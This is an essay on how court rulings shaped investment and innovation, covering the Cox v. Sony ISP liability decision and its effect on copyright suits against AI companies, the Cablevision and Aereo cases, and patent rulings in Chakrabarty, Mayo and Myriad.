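Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers University, interviewed 31 chief executives, founders and vice-presidents from technology companies, venture capital firms and record labels for a 2012 article on how much damage the *Napster* litigation had done. Carrier concluded that the decision led to losses in innovation, venture capital, markets and licensing (Kuba, 2012, *Study*). Steven Marks, a lawyer for the record industry's trade association, rejected this in *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation”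 Myth*, arguing that the years after *Napster* were full of new licences and investment in music services. In *Copyright and Innovation* (2013), Carrier replied that Marks put too much weight on old business models. He also found it ironic that Marks was so upbeat about new technologies that the labels had tried to suppress.

The interviews are good evidence of how founders and investors thought about legal risk, but they don't show how much less music technology there was as a result. *Carrier (2012)*, the article's entry in the Copyright Evidence database of empirical studies, records no comparison across groups or countries. The interviewees were recalling events from about a decade earlier, and many had a stake in who got the blame. The dot-com crash had also begun in 2000, so many music start-ups would have lost funding even if Napster had won. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews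 legal scholarship, mentions two products that seem to show little chilling effect: the Slingbox, which sent a home's television signal over the internet, and the cable company Cablevision's remote recorder.

### Cox and the 163,148 notices

In the 1990s, internet providers worried about being held liable for their users' copyright infringement. Congress gave them some protection in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which created "safe harbours" that shield a provider from damages if it meets certain conditions. To qualify, every provider must have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Companies that host files must also remove infringing ones when a copyright owner notifies them, a system known as notice and takedown. The Act does not require providers to monitor their users.

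Cox is one of the largest American internet providers, with about six million subscribers according to the National Law Review. Over about two years, a company working for Sony and other music owners sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox had a thirteen-step policy that began with polite warnings. During those two years it cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. In a separate lawsuit, a court had already found that Cox did not qualify for the safe harbour because it had not reasonably carried out its own policy.

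The jury in the Sony case awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit threw out the finding of vicarious liability because subscribers paid Cox the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed, so Cox did not profit directly from the infringement. The court upheld the finding of contributory infringement because Cox had kept serving particular customers whom it expected to infringe again, and it ordered a new trial on damages. Cox said a second jury could award as much as $1.5 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026). That is about the statutory maximum of $150,000 for each of the 10,017 works.

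On 25 March 2026, all nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, as Grokster did, or that its service is "tailored to that infringement", meaning that it has no substantial lawful use. Cox had discouraged infringement, though feebly, and internet access has many lawful uses.

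Lower courts had long held that someone who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it was liable. Thomas rejected that standard. He reasoned that when Congress wants to make one person liable for another's infringement, it normally says so in the statute, and the Copyright Act contains no such provision. The Court would therefore recognise only the kinds of contributory liability it had already accepted. The music companies argued that the DMCA's safe harbours would be pointless if providers had no duty to cut off repeat infringers. Thomas answered that the safe harbours are defences and do not create liability.

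Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the majority's new limit on liability. She read the earlier cases as leaving room for other kinds of liability, such as aiding and abetting, which requires a person to knowingly help someone else do wrong and to intend to help. She concluded that Cox lacked that intent because it could not know who was infringing. A notice identified only a connection, which might be used by a family, a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, a hospital or a university residence. She objected that the majority had made the safe harbours obsolete, since internet providers no longer face a realistic risk of contributory liability whatever they know or do.

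Ochoa also argues that the majority never dealt with a difference between recorder sellers and internet providers. A company that sells a recorder does not know which buyers will misuse it, but an internet provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can learn which accounts are infringing. AEI's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* describes extending the Betamax rule to services like internet access as a useful clarification.

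### AI companies and their users' output

Before *Cox*, courts let copyright owners sue AI companies for helping users to infringe, such as by supplying song lyrics or pictures of film characters. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York allowed such a claim by the *New York Times* and other news organisations against OpenAI (IPWatchdog, *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive*, 2025). That October, a California judge let music publishers bring a similar claim against Anthropic because they had plausibly alleged that it knew people were using its chatbot to produce lyrics (Law360, *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic*, 2025).

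After *Cox*, knowing about infringement was no longer enough to make a company contributorily liable. The publishers dropped their secondary claims against Anthropic, and the *Times* abandoned its contributory claim against OpenAI, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). In August 2026, Stein permanently dismissed the news organisations' claims over users' output. He also refused to let the *Times* add a claim that Microsoft had built a computing platform specifically to train OpenAI's models, though his reason was that the *Times* had not justified adding it so late. Another publisher, Ziff Davis, kept the right to revive its claims about newer models, including GPT-5, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

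Copyright owners still have four ways to reach an AI company over its users' output:

- **Tailoring.** Chatbots and image generators have many lawful uses, so a claim against the whole product will usually fail. A claim against one component may not. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors sued over scripts that allegedly downloaded and prepared a dataset containing pirated books. In May 2026 a California judge let the claim proceed because the scripts, unlike the larger toolkit that contained them, plausibly had no lawful use, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains.
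- **Inducement.** Advertising can show that a company encourages infringement. In 2025, before *Cox*, a New York judge allowed publishers to sue the AI company Cohere partly because it had promoted its model as a way to get the news, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025).
- **Vicarious liability.** *Cox* did not address it. Disney and Warner Bros. relied on it, as well as on inducement, when they opposed a request by the image generator Midjourney for judgment in its favour, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026).
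- **Direct infringement.** A court may decide that the company, and not the user, made the copy. No intent or knowledge is then necessary. In May 2026 a California judge let studios pursue both direct and secondary claims against the Chinese company MiniMax, whose video generator allegedly produced near-perfect likenesses of their characters, as Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports.

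The direct claim is probably the most dangerous for AI companies. An internet provider carries a file that a subscriber chose, but an image generator draws the picture itself, and the user may have typed only a character's name. *Cox* also does not cover copying for training, which the company does itself. Vicarious liability may depend partly on how a company charges. The Fourth Circuit's reasoning about flat monthly fees would help a chatbot sold by subscription more than an image generator that charges for each picture. Ochoa expects some courts to find that services funded by advertising profit directly from infringement. An AI company can see and refuse individual prompts, so it would have more difficulty than Cox denying that it can supervise its users.

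### Whether the rule rewards looking away

Suppose an image generator could install a filter that blocks requests for protected characters. The filter costs $5 million a year and prevents users from infringing 1,000 works, for which a court might award $30,000 each, or $30 million in total. A company that expected to lose a contributory infringement suit one time in three would save $10 million in expected damages by installing the filter, so its safety incentive was $5 million. If *Cox* removes that risk and no other claim could succeed, the incentive falls to minus $5 million. The filter would still save money if the company thought it had more than a one-in-six chance of losing on a surviving claim.

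Critics of *Cox* object that it lets a company receive thousands of specific warnings, ignore them and keep the customers' money. Cox was willing to disconnect people who didn't pay. Sotomayor made a similar objection, writing that the ruling removes providers' reason to meet the conditions of the safe harbours.

Defenders of *Cox* can reasonably reply that the ruling does not reward ignorance over knowledge. Under the *Napster* rule, a company that looked closely at what its users were doing learned things that could make it liable, so it had a reason not to look, and Grokster's design shows how far companies would go to avoid knowing. After *Cox*, knowledge alone creates no contributory liability, so a company can study misuse of its product more safely. But the ruling gives the company little reason to act on what it learns.

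Defenders also argue that disconnecting a household punishes everyone in it for what one person may have done, and that people need internet access for work and school. Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) welcomed the ruling as a protection for the internet. Copyright owners can still sue the infringers themselves, although suing thousands of individuals is slow and expensive. Ochoa would have preferred Sotomayor's approach, but expects companies that host files to keep removing infringing ones, because the safe harbour also protects them from direct and vicarious claims.

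Some judges may also resist a literal reading. A photographer sent Twitter, now X, more than 100 takedown notices and alleged that it did nothing. Six days after *Cox*, a California judge let the case proceed, noting that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. This was one trial court's ruling on allegations, and it is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's requirement of inducement or tailoring.

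The argument that enforcement harms innocent people is much weaker for AI companies than for internet providers. Cox's main sanction was to cut off a customer's whole connection, but an AI company can refuse one request and answer the next. A badly made filter will block some lawful requests, such as parodies, but nobody loses access to the service. If judges ignore this difference when they apply *Cox* to AI, AI companies will get the protection the Court gave internet providers.

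## The Cablevision recorder: a ruling whose effect on investment was measured

Sony won the Betamax case partly because it had no further contact with a recorder after selling it. In March 2006 Cablevision, a cable company operating mainly around New York City, announced a recorder that would save programmes to a hard disk in the company's building instead of a box under the customer's television. Customers would still press "record" on a remote control.

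Cablevision's planned recorder split the stream of data from its channels in two. One stream went to homes as before. The other passed through buffers, areas of temporary memory that held at most 1.2 seconds of each channel before new data overwrote the old. If a customer had asked to record a programme, the system copied it from a buffer to disk space reserved for that customer. If 1,000 customers recorded the same episode of *The Wire*, the system made 1,000 copies, and each customer could play only their own. One shared copy would have taken far less storage, but the separate copies were crucial to Cablevision's defence.

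### Who presses the button

Film studios and television networks, including Fox, Disney, CBS and Cartoon Network, sued in May 2006, before the service had started. They claimed that Cablevision copied their programmes in its buffers, copied them again onto customers' disk space, and performed them in public whenever it played a recording back. The two sides then agreed that the plaintiffs would allege only direct infringement and Cablevision would not plead fair use. The Betamax ruling therefore could not settle the matter, because it concerned contributory infringement and the fairness of home taping. The main question was whether Cablevision or its customers made the copies.

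In *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp. v. Cablevision Sys. Corp.* (2007), Judge Denny Chin ruled for the networks on all three claims. He thought the service was closer to video on demand, for which Cablevision already bought licences, than to a home video recorder. The buyer of a recorder owns it and can carry it to a friend's house, whereas Cablevision would own the equipment, staff it day and night, and decide which channels customers could record. It had considered allowing 12 or 50 before settling on all 170. Chin also held that the buffers copied programmes, because every moment of a programme passed through them, even though they held only moments at a time. He held that the playbacks were public because Cablevision would be sending the same programme to many subscribers. He barred the service unless Cablevision obtained licences. In *The Cablevision Decision* (2007), the copyright scholar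 William Patry thought the opinion spent too long on the technology and explained the central legal issues poorly.

On 4 August 2008 the Second Circuit, in *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc.*, reversed Chin on every claim. On the first claim, Judge John Walker wrote that the Copyright Act counts something as a copy only if it lasts "for a period of more than transitory duration", and 1.2 seconds was too short. On the second, he compared Cablevision to the owner of a shop with a self-service photocopier. When a customer asks an employee to copy a book, the shop does the copying, but when a customer operates the machine, the customer does it. Cablevision's system carried out customers' commands automatically, so the customers made the recordings. On the third, Walker considered who could receive each transmission. Each one ran from a customer's copy to that customer's box,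 so only one household could receive it and it was not public.

Walker warned that a content delivery network could not generally escape liability just by giving every subscriber a separate copy. He left open whether Cablevision could be liable for contributory infringement, a claim the television networks had not brought. In June 2009 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The photocopier argument matters for AI because the ruling binds the New York trial judges hearing several of the copyright suits against AI companies. A company that runs an image generator can argue that it also just operates a machine that its users control, though Cablevision's customers chose exactly which programme to record.

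### Why investors cared

If owning the disks had meant that Cablevision made the copies, the same reasoning could have applied to cloud companies, which store music and films uploaded by customers on their own servers. Venture capitalists had reason to watch the case because record companies had already sued Napster's backers.

Investors anticipate rulings, so only a ruling that surprises them can show a clean effect on investment. *Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) tested for surprise by comparing the share returns of 25 listed companies with cloud businesses, on the day of the appeal ruling and the day after, with the returns predicted from the movement of the whole market. The shares did better than predicted by 1.2 to 1.4 per cent on average, and 18 of the 25 companies beat the prediction. After Chin's earlier ruling, 22 such companies did about 0.5 per cent worse than predicted,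 which was mostly within the range of chance. That fits press accounts saying that Chin had confirmed what most people already took the law to be. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *“DVR as a Service” Isn’t Copyright Infringement* that the Second Circuit had to override a lot of adverse precedent, and he was not sure that other circuits would follow.

The share-price test probably overstates the certainty of its result because it treats the 25 companies as independent evidence. All of them traded on the same two days, so any other technology news would have moved their share prices together.

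### Subtracting one change from another

Lerner and Rafert used difference-in-differences to estimate how much money the ruling attracted. Suppose a court in country A legalises delivery drones. Before the ruling, drone start-ups received 4 per cent of technology investment in A and 2 per cent in country B. Afterwards, they received 9 per cent in A and 4 per cent in B. The share rose by five percentage points in A, but it also rose by two in B, which had no ruling. Subtracting B's change from A's gives an estimated effect of three percentage points.

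The method assumes that A would have gained the same two points as B without the ruling. If A's share had instead doubled without the ruling, as B's did, it would have reached 8 per cent, and the ruling would account for only one point. The data cannot show which assumption is right.

Lerner and Rafert compared venture investment in cloud companies in the United States and the European Union before and after the ruling. They collected 2,009 investments in 243 cloud companies and measured the share of all venture investment in information technology that went to those companies each quarter. The comparison covered the ten quarters before the ruling and the ten quarters starting in July 2008.

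| Cloud companies' share of IT venture investment | 2006 to mid-2008 | Mid-2008 to 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.18% | 6.34% | +3.16 points |
| European Union | 1.17% | 1.76% | +0.59 points |
| Difference | | | 2.57 points |

Applied to the American total, 2.57 points come to about $730 million over two and a half years, or $728 million after adjusting for economic growth and the spread of broadband. Using dollars instead of shares gives about $1.2 billion, or $1.3 billion with the same adjustments.

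Three further tests checked whether the ruling caused the rise. Internet companies in general did not gain in the United States relative to Europe, so the rise was not part of a wider boom. Companies that rent out storage and computing power, whose customers are the most likely to upload copyrighted files, gained 1.17 points, while the gain for companies that sell ready-made software over the internet was not statistically significant. The third test compared New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the Second Circuit's rulings bind courts, with the rest of the country. The odds that a venture deal went to a cloud company rose almost fourfold in those three states and less than twofold elsewhere.

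### How much weight the estimate can bear

The headline estimate of the ruling's effect, $728 million to $1.3 billion, is larger than the actual rise in investment. American cloud companies raised $1.31 billion in the ten quarters before the ruling and $1.85 billion in the ten after it, an increase of $537 million. If the effect was $728 million, investment would otherwise have fallen to about $1.1 billion, which is believable because the financial crisis cut venture investment in information technology by about 30 per cent. If the effect was $1.3 billion, investment would otherwise have fallen to less than half its earlier level, which is hard to believe of a business growing so quickly.

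The result also depends on whether changes are compared in dollars or in proportion, as in the drone example. Measured in dollars, cloud investment rose by 41 per cent in the United States and 27 per cent in Europe. If American investment had grown at the European rate, it would have been only about $185 million lower. Lerner and Rafert say their result holds when they use logarithms, which compare proportional changes, but they do not publish those figures. Even with their own method, the margin of error around the $730 million estimate runs from roughly $75 million to $1.4 billion.

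Europe is a weak benchmark because its cloud companies received so little investment, an average of $7 million a quarter before the ruling and $8.9 million after, with a single quarter supplying more than a third of the later total. The list of companies may also be skewed towards the later period. Most were included because a database described them with the word "cloud", which only became fashionable around the time of the ruling, and others came from lists of promising cloud companies published between 2009 and 2011. A similar start-up that failed in 2007 would have been easier to miss.

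The test by type of company does not establish that the ruling affected storage and computing companies more than ready-made software companies. The estimated gain was 1.17 points for storage and computing and 0.89 points for ready-made software. The software estimate was not statistically significant, mainly because it was less precise.

Lehman Brothers collapsed six weeks after the ruling, and the financial crisis hit both continents. Using shares of investment removes much of the crisis's effect on the comparison, but not all of it. Companies short of cash may have preferred renting computers to buying them, for instance, and American start-ups were better placed to sell to them. Cloud computing was also growing for technical reasons. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, and Microsoft launched a rival service in late 2009. Lerner and Rafert reply that the 2006 launches had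 little visible effect on venture investment, and that the gap between the United States and Europe was not widening before the ruling. The economist Jonathan Haskel (2012), in *How does copyright law affect investment?*, observed that the American rise came some time after the decision. Some delay is expected because venture deals typically take six to twelve months to arrange, but it also leaves more time for other causes to affect investment.

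The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members included Google and Microsoft, paid for the first version of the study, Lerner's *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment* (2011). It gave the same dollar range and added that this might equal $2 billion to $5 billion of ordinary research spending. That estimate relied on earlier work showing that a dollar of venture capital produced three to four times as many manufacturing patents as a dollar of corporate research. Opponents of two bills to strengthen online copyright enforcement put the study in Protect Innovation's lobbying material. A sympathetic commentator asked in Techdirt's *Study Shows How SOPA/PIPA Will Harm Investment In Key Innovations* (2011) how far the numbers showed causation. The funding is a reason for caution, although the 2015 paper includes enough detail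 for others to check its main calculations. Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis with another list of companies.

More investment does not necessarily leave society better off. Lerner and Rafert say they cannot judge overall welfare because they could not observe spending by large corporations or the long-run effect on film and television production. Their main measure would also show a gain if investors moved money from another kind of American software start-up into a cloud company.

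The evidence suggests that the ruling drew some venture money into American cloud companies. The amount is much less certain, and a figure in the lower half of the published range, or below it, seems a safer guess. One ruling provides only one comparison, whereas economists studying patents have pooled many court decisions.

### France and Germany

European courts heard similar cases. Wizzgo, a French service, recorded television programmes online for its users. In November 2008 a Paris court ruled that Wizzgo infringed copyright and awarded more than €440,000 in damages. Other French services like it closed immediately.

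In Germany the broadcasters RTL and Sat.1 sued Shift.tv and Save.tv, and lower courts reached conflicting results between 2006 and 2007. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice sent the cases back, holding that the services might still be retransmitting the broadcasts unlawfully even if customers made the recordings through an automatic process. In 2011 an appeals court in Dresden found that Save.tv's customers made their own copies, as Cablevision's did. But Save.tv still needed a licence to retransmit the broadcasts, and it could not get one.

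Lerner and Rafert estimate that, relative to the rest of the EU, the French ruling cut venture investment in French cloud companies by about $2 million a quarter, and the German rulings cut it in Germany by about $0.5 million. In their data, French cloud companies received no venture investment from 2006 until the ruling, and an average of about $0.45 million a quarter afterwards. German cloud companies received none in the two and a half years before or after the first German ruling. Investment in both countries was already zero and could not fall, so the evidence is that they failed to share in growth elsewhere, which may have had many causes.

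The estimates also vary greatly with the method. An earlier version of the study put the declines at $4.6 million a quarter in France and $2.8 million in Germany, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Study Finds EU Copyright Law Harms Investment In Cloud Computing* (2012). The legal blog Ipso Jure, in *Copyright has adverse effect on investment in cloud* (2012), called a handful of court decisions "a rather narrow range of scapegoats". The American half of the study is much stronger.

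### Aereo and its antennas

In 2012 a start-up, Aereo, began streaming broadcast television to subscribers in New York. It chose the city to take advantage of the Cablevision ruling, according to a press report that Lerner and Rafert cite. When a user picked a programme, a tiny antenna assigned to that user in Aereo's building received it, and the system saved a copy for that user alone and streamed from it. Aereo paid the broadcasters nothing. In 2013 the Second Circuit relied on the Cablevision ruling in refusing to stop Aereo. Chin, by then an appeal judge, dissented.

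The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo by six votes to three in June 2014. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that Aereo was doing much the same thing as the cable systems that Congress had brought under copyright in 1976, and that its thousands of separate antennas and copies made no difference that a viewer would notice. He concluded that Aereo was performing the programmes and doing so publicly. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, objected that the majority had judged Aereo by its resemblance to cable television, when its customers chose the programmes and started the equipment.

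In the 2014 Aereo ruling, Justice Breyer wrote that the Court was not deciding the status of cloud storage or remote recorders. The Aereo and Cablevision rulings are compatible because Cablevision had a licence to show its channels live and added a recorder, while Aereo had no licence. But the Court gave no general test to replace the Second Circuit's, which left cloud companies less certain which services infringed copyright. Measuring the Aereo ruling's effect on investment would be useful because it moved the law in the opposite direction, but Lerner and Rafert's investment data end in 2010.

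Cablevision and Aereo both spent extra money to design their systems around copyright law. Storing a thousand copies of one episode, or tuning a thousand antennas to one station, did nothing to reduce the harm to copyright owners. The spending helped such services pass the legal test until the Supreme Court changed the test for services like Aereo's.

Aereo suspended its service three days after the ruling. It then asked for the compulsory licence that cable companies have, arguing that the Court had just called it their equivalent. The Copyright Office would not accept it as a cable system, and in October a judge barred it from streaming live programmes. It filed for bankruptcy the next month. It had raised $95.6 million in venture capital, according to Streaming Media's *Aereo Assets Raise $2 Million at Auction, TiVo Gets the Trademark*, and had hoped the auction would bring in between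 $4 million and $31.2 million. TiVo, which makes video recorders, paid $1 million for the trademarks, domain names and customer lists. A patent firm bought the patents for $225,000, and an equipment dealer paid $320,000 for some hardware. Nobody bought the antennas, according to Harvard Law School's *TiVo* (2015).

The broadcasters fared little better than Aereo's investors because Aereo, like many start-ups, had too little money to pay a large judgment. The broadcasters settled copyright claims of more than $99 million for $950,000, less than the lawyers and other advisers earned from the bankruptcy, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Aereo Settlement with Broadcasters Wins Court Approval*.

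## Biotechnology: patents on organisms and genes

The Cablevision and Aereo rulings were about what a company may do with other people's work, but courts can also affect investment by deciding what a company may patent. A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. US law allows patents on any new and useful "process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter". In 1980 the Supreme Court held that those words covered a living bacterium. It held in 2012 that they did not cover a natural relationship used to set a drug dose, and in 2013 that they did not cover a gene merely taken out of the body.

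### The oil-eating bacterium

Some bacteria can digest one component of crude oil because they carry a particular plasmid, a small piece of DNA separate from the chromosome. In the 1970s, treating an oil spill with bacteria meant using a mixture of species, only some of which survived to attack the oil. Ananda Chakrabarty, a microbiologist at General Electric, found a way to put four plasmids into one bacterium, which could break down several components by itself.

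Chakrabarty applied for a patent in 1972. The examiner allowed the claims on the method of making the bacteria and on a floating carrier, such as straw, with the bacteria added. He refused the claims on the bacteria themselves because he considered them products of nature and because they were alive. A patent appeals court disagreed, and the Patent Office took the case to the Supreme Court.

In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the Court ruled five to four for Chakrabarty. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had deliberately chosen broad words, and that committee reports from 1952 referred to patents on "anything under the sun that is made by man". Nobody could patent a law of nature or a mineral found in the ground, but a human invention could qualify even if it was alive. Chakrabarty's bacterium qualified because it had "markedly different characteristics from any found in nature".

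Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that Congress had already dealt with living inventions. It had passed special statutes for new plants in 1930 and 1970, which would have been unnecessary if the general law covered them, and the 1970 Act expressly excluded bacteria. He concluded that only Congress should extend patents further. Burger replied that the 1930 Act had solved other problems, such as the difficulty of describing in writing a plant that differed from older ones only in colour or perfume. The Court read the patent statute broadly and told Congress to amend it if it disagreed, whereas in the piano-roll and cable cases it had read an old statute narrowly and left the new technology to Congress.

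### Whether the ruling created an industry

Coyne (2021) gives the usual account, that the decision let young biotechnology companies patent their living products and profit from genetic engineering. But three other events favoured the same companies within the next six months, so the decision's effect is hard to separate from theirs.

| Date in 1980 | Event | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June | *Chakrabarty* ruling | Patents on engineered organisms |
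| 14 October | Genentech's first public share sale | Proof that investors would buy shares in a biotechnology company |
| 2 December | Cohen-Boyer patent | A basic gene-splicing method, which Stanford licensed widely |
| 12 December | Bayh-Dole Act | University ownership of patents on federally funded inventions |

Genentech sold its shares at $35, and within an hour they were trading at more than twice that price. The Chakrabarty ruling may have contributed, but the company was already four years old and had used bacteria to make human insulin in 1978. The Cohen-Boyer patent covered a method, a type of claim the examiner had already allowed in Chakrabarty's case. The effect of the Bayh-Dole Act is also hard to isolate. American universities had spun out 8,791 start-ups since its passage, of which 45 per cent were still active in 2011, according to *Commercial Opportunities and Ethical Pitfalls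 in Personalized Medicine*, but that count covers every field.

Genentech asked the Court to uphold the patent, arguing that patents helped attract private money to research. Two associations of patent lawyers took the same side. The drug manufacturers' association and the University of California also filed briefs, but no venture capital firm did. Burger noted that much research had taken place when nobody could be sure of a patent, and wrote that the decision might speed up research or slow it down, "but that is all".

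A defeat would also have hurt companies less than the usual account implies. Brennan pointed out that Chakrabarty would have kept the patents on his processes. Process patents are weaker, because a rival can look for another way to make the same organism, but they still have value. Many of the industry's early products were proteins, such as insulin and growth hormone, rather than organisms, and companies patented the genes that encoded them (Cook-Deegan and Niehaus, 2014, *After Myriad*). Congress had twice passed laws for plant breeders and could have done the same for microbiologists.

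The ruling probably made biotechnology more attractive to investors, but the only evidence is its timing, and there is no comparison group that was affected by the ruling but not by the other events of that year. This is too little to support the claim that the ruling created the industry. The ruling's influence on later patents is easier to trace. The Patent Office went on to grant patents on thousands of genes, and in 2001 the Supreme Court extended the same broad reading of patent law to new breeds of crop plant.

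### The risks the Court declined to weigh

Opponents of Chakrabarty's patent quoted scientists, including Nobel laureates, who feared that genetic engineering could spread pollution and disease, reduce genetic diversity or even threaten the human race. Burger called these arguments forceful but set them aside for two reasons. First, he wrote that refusing patents would not stop the research. Second, courts could not investigate such dangers as legislatures could, so the arguments belonged with Congress and the executive.

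The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already set conditions in 1976 for the genetic research it funded, and it relaxed them in 1978. Opponents of genetic engineering later had more success with environmental law. The University of California wanted to spray a field with bacteria engineered to protect crops from frost, and in 1985 a federal appeals court upheld an order stopping the test because the NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects.

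The *Chakrabarty* ruling let companies earn more from organisms by patenting them, but it did not set safety rules. A patent does not change the share of any harm that a company must pay for, so the company's incentive to take a given precaution stays about the same. The ruling would mainly increase risk if the prospect of a patent led to more research and more companies releasing more organisms. Patents may also reduce risk slightly, because a start-up with a valuable patent has more to lose in a lawsuit than one with no assets.

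### Mayo, Myriad and the limits of ownership

For thirty years, patent lawyers assumed that diagnostic methods and genes isolated from the body could be patented. The Supreme Court rejected both assumptions in unanimous rulings.

The patent in *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012) covered measuring the metabolites of thiopurine drugs, which treat inflammation, to decide whether to change the dose. Metabolites are the substances the body turns a drug into. The Court held that the link between metabolite levels and the drug's effect was a law of nature, and that the patent added too little to it to qualify for a patent. The ruling opened many gene patents to the same objection, because they claimed any method of detecting a particular variant.

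The second case was about the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2. Women with certain variants of these genes have a 40 to 80 per cent lifetime chance of developing breast cancer, compared with about 12 per cent for women in general. Myriad Genetics, a Utah company, held patents on both genes. In 2009 the American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of 20 plaintiffs, including patients, doctors and laboratory directors. The trial judge struck down all the challenged claims. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, reinstated the claims on DNA molecules by two votes to one. One judge in the majority reasoned that isolating a gene breaks chemical bonds and so makes a new molecule, while the other was reluctant to upset decades of business decisions.

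In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a natural stretch of DNA is not patentable merely because someone has isolated it. Complementary DNA (cDNA), a laboratory-made version that leaves out the non-coding parts of a gene, can still qualify. The ruling left *Chakrabarty* in place. That decision had already excluded products of nature, and it concerned a new bacterium that Chakrabarty had made, whereas Myriad had found an existing gene.

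Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues argue in *Sorry you asked?* (2024) that the Court's reasoning was inconsistent, because it rejected claims on natural DNA for the information it carries but accepted claims on cDNA for its chemical structure. A strict rule against patenting anything found in nature would also exclude valuable antibiotics and hormones. Lower courts have applied the rulings strictly. In 2015 the Federal Circuit struck down a patent on a test that examines a fetus's DNA in its mother's blood, even though the test was a major advance. A Senate bill introduced in 2023 would again allow patents on isolated genes and diagnostic methods, but GovTrack, which tracks legislation, gave it a 2 per cent chance of becoming law. The Court also extended the *Mayo* test to software in *Alice* (2014).

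### The price and supply of breast cancer gene tests

Before the ruling, Myriad was the only commercial laboratory offering full BRCA testing in the United States. Nine laboratories had left the market after Myriad began to assert its patents. By the end of 2013, it had performed more than a million tests and earned over $2.8 billion from them. According to *Constructing narratives of heroism and villainy*, its list price in 2012 was about $3,300, somewhat higher than ten years earlier, although the cost of sequencing DNA had fallen sharply. A test for large rearrangements, a kind of mutation the standard test could miss, cost another $700. One oncologist told the trial court that a third to a half of the patients she wanted tested did not meet Myriad's criteria for the extra test, though she thought most of them should have it.

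Two competitors, Ambry Genetics and Gene by Gene, announced BRCA tests on the day of the ruling. Gene by Gene advertised a full test for $995, far less than Myriad charged. The gap was smaller for narrower tests. Ambry charged $400 to look for a mutation already known in a patient's family, and Myriad charged $475. Myriad sued its new rivals over patent claims that the Supreme Court had not considered, and lost. By 2014 it was preparing a 25-gene test priced at $4,000 to $4,500, about what it had charged to test the two BRCA genes.

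There is strong evidence that the ruling let in competitors, because the patents had kept them out and they entered the same day. The fall in price and the growth in testing had several causes. Sequencing became about 10,000 times cheaper over this period, which made it practical to test many genes at once. In 2013 the government also clarified that insurers must cover BRCA tests at no cost to the patient, and in May of that year the actor Angelina Jolie disclosed her result. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in BRCA1/2 and Multigene Panel Testing* found that the odds of being tested were ten times higher for young breast cancer patients diagnosed after 2013 than for those diagnosed before 2008, but all these changes happened between the two periods, so the comparison can't isolate the ruling's effect.

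The patents mattered most for tests that cover many genes at once, because laboratories had left patented genes out for fear of being sued. Between January 2014 and March 2018, the number of tests covering BRCA1 and BRCA2 along with other genes grew more than tenfold. Cook-Deegan and colleagues see this as the rulings' main effect.

### Why two studies of the genome disagree

The Supreme Court justified its *Myriad* ruling partly by the concern that gene patents would hold back later research. Economists have tested whether they do in two ways and got different answers.

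Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied genes that the company Celera sequenced before the publicly funded Human Genome Project did. The public project put its results online within a day. Celera published a draft genome in 2001 but let people use it only under contract. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Celera's rights to each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

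Celera held 1,682 genes in this way. By 2009 these genes averaged 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001, and 3.0 per cent of them featured in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent. Part of this gap arose because the public project had started with genes that scientists already thought important. Williams therefore compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the two groups had attracted similar amounts of research beforehand. Scientists' knowledge of the effects of the genes released in 2003 remained about a year behind.

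Williams estimates the overall reduction in research and products at 20 to 30 per cent. Estimates for publications range from about 12 to 45 per cent, depending on the method. The effect on total research may be smaller, because some scientists may have worked on other genes instead. Competition from Celera also appears to have made the public project finish sooner, a benefit Williams did not try to measure.

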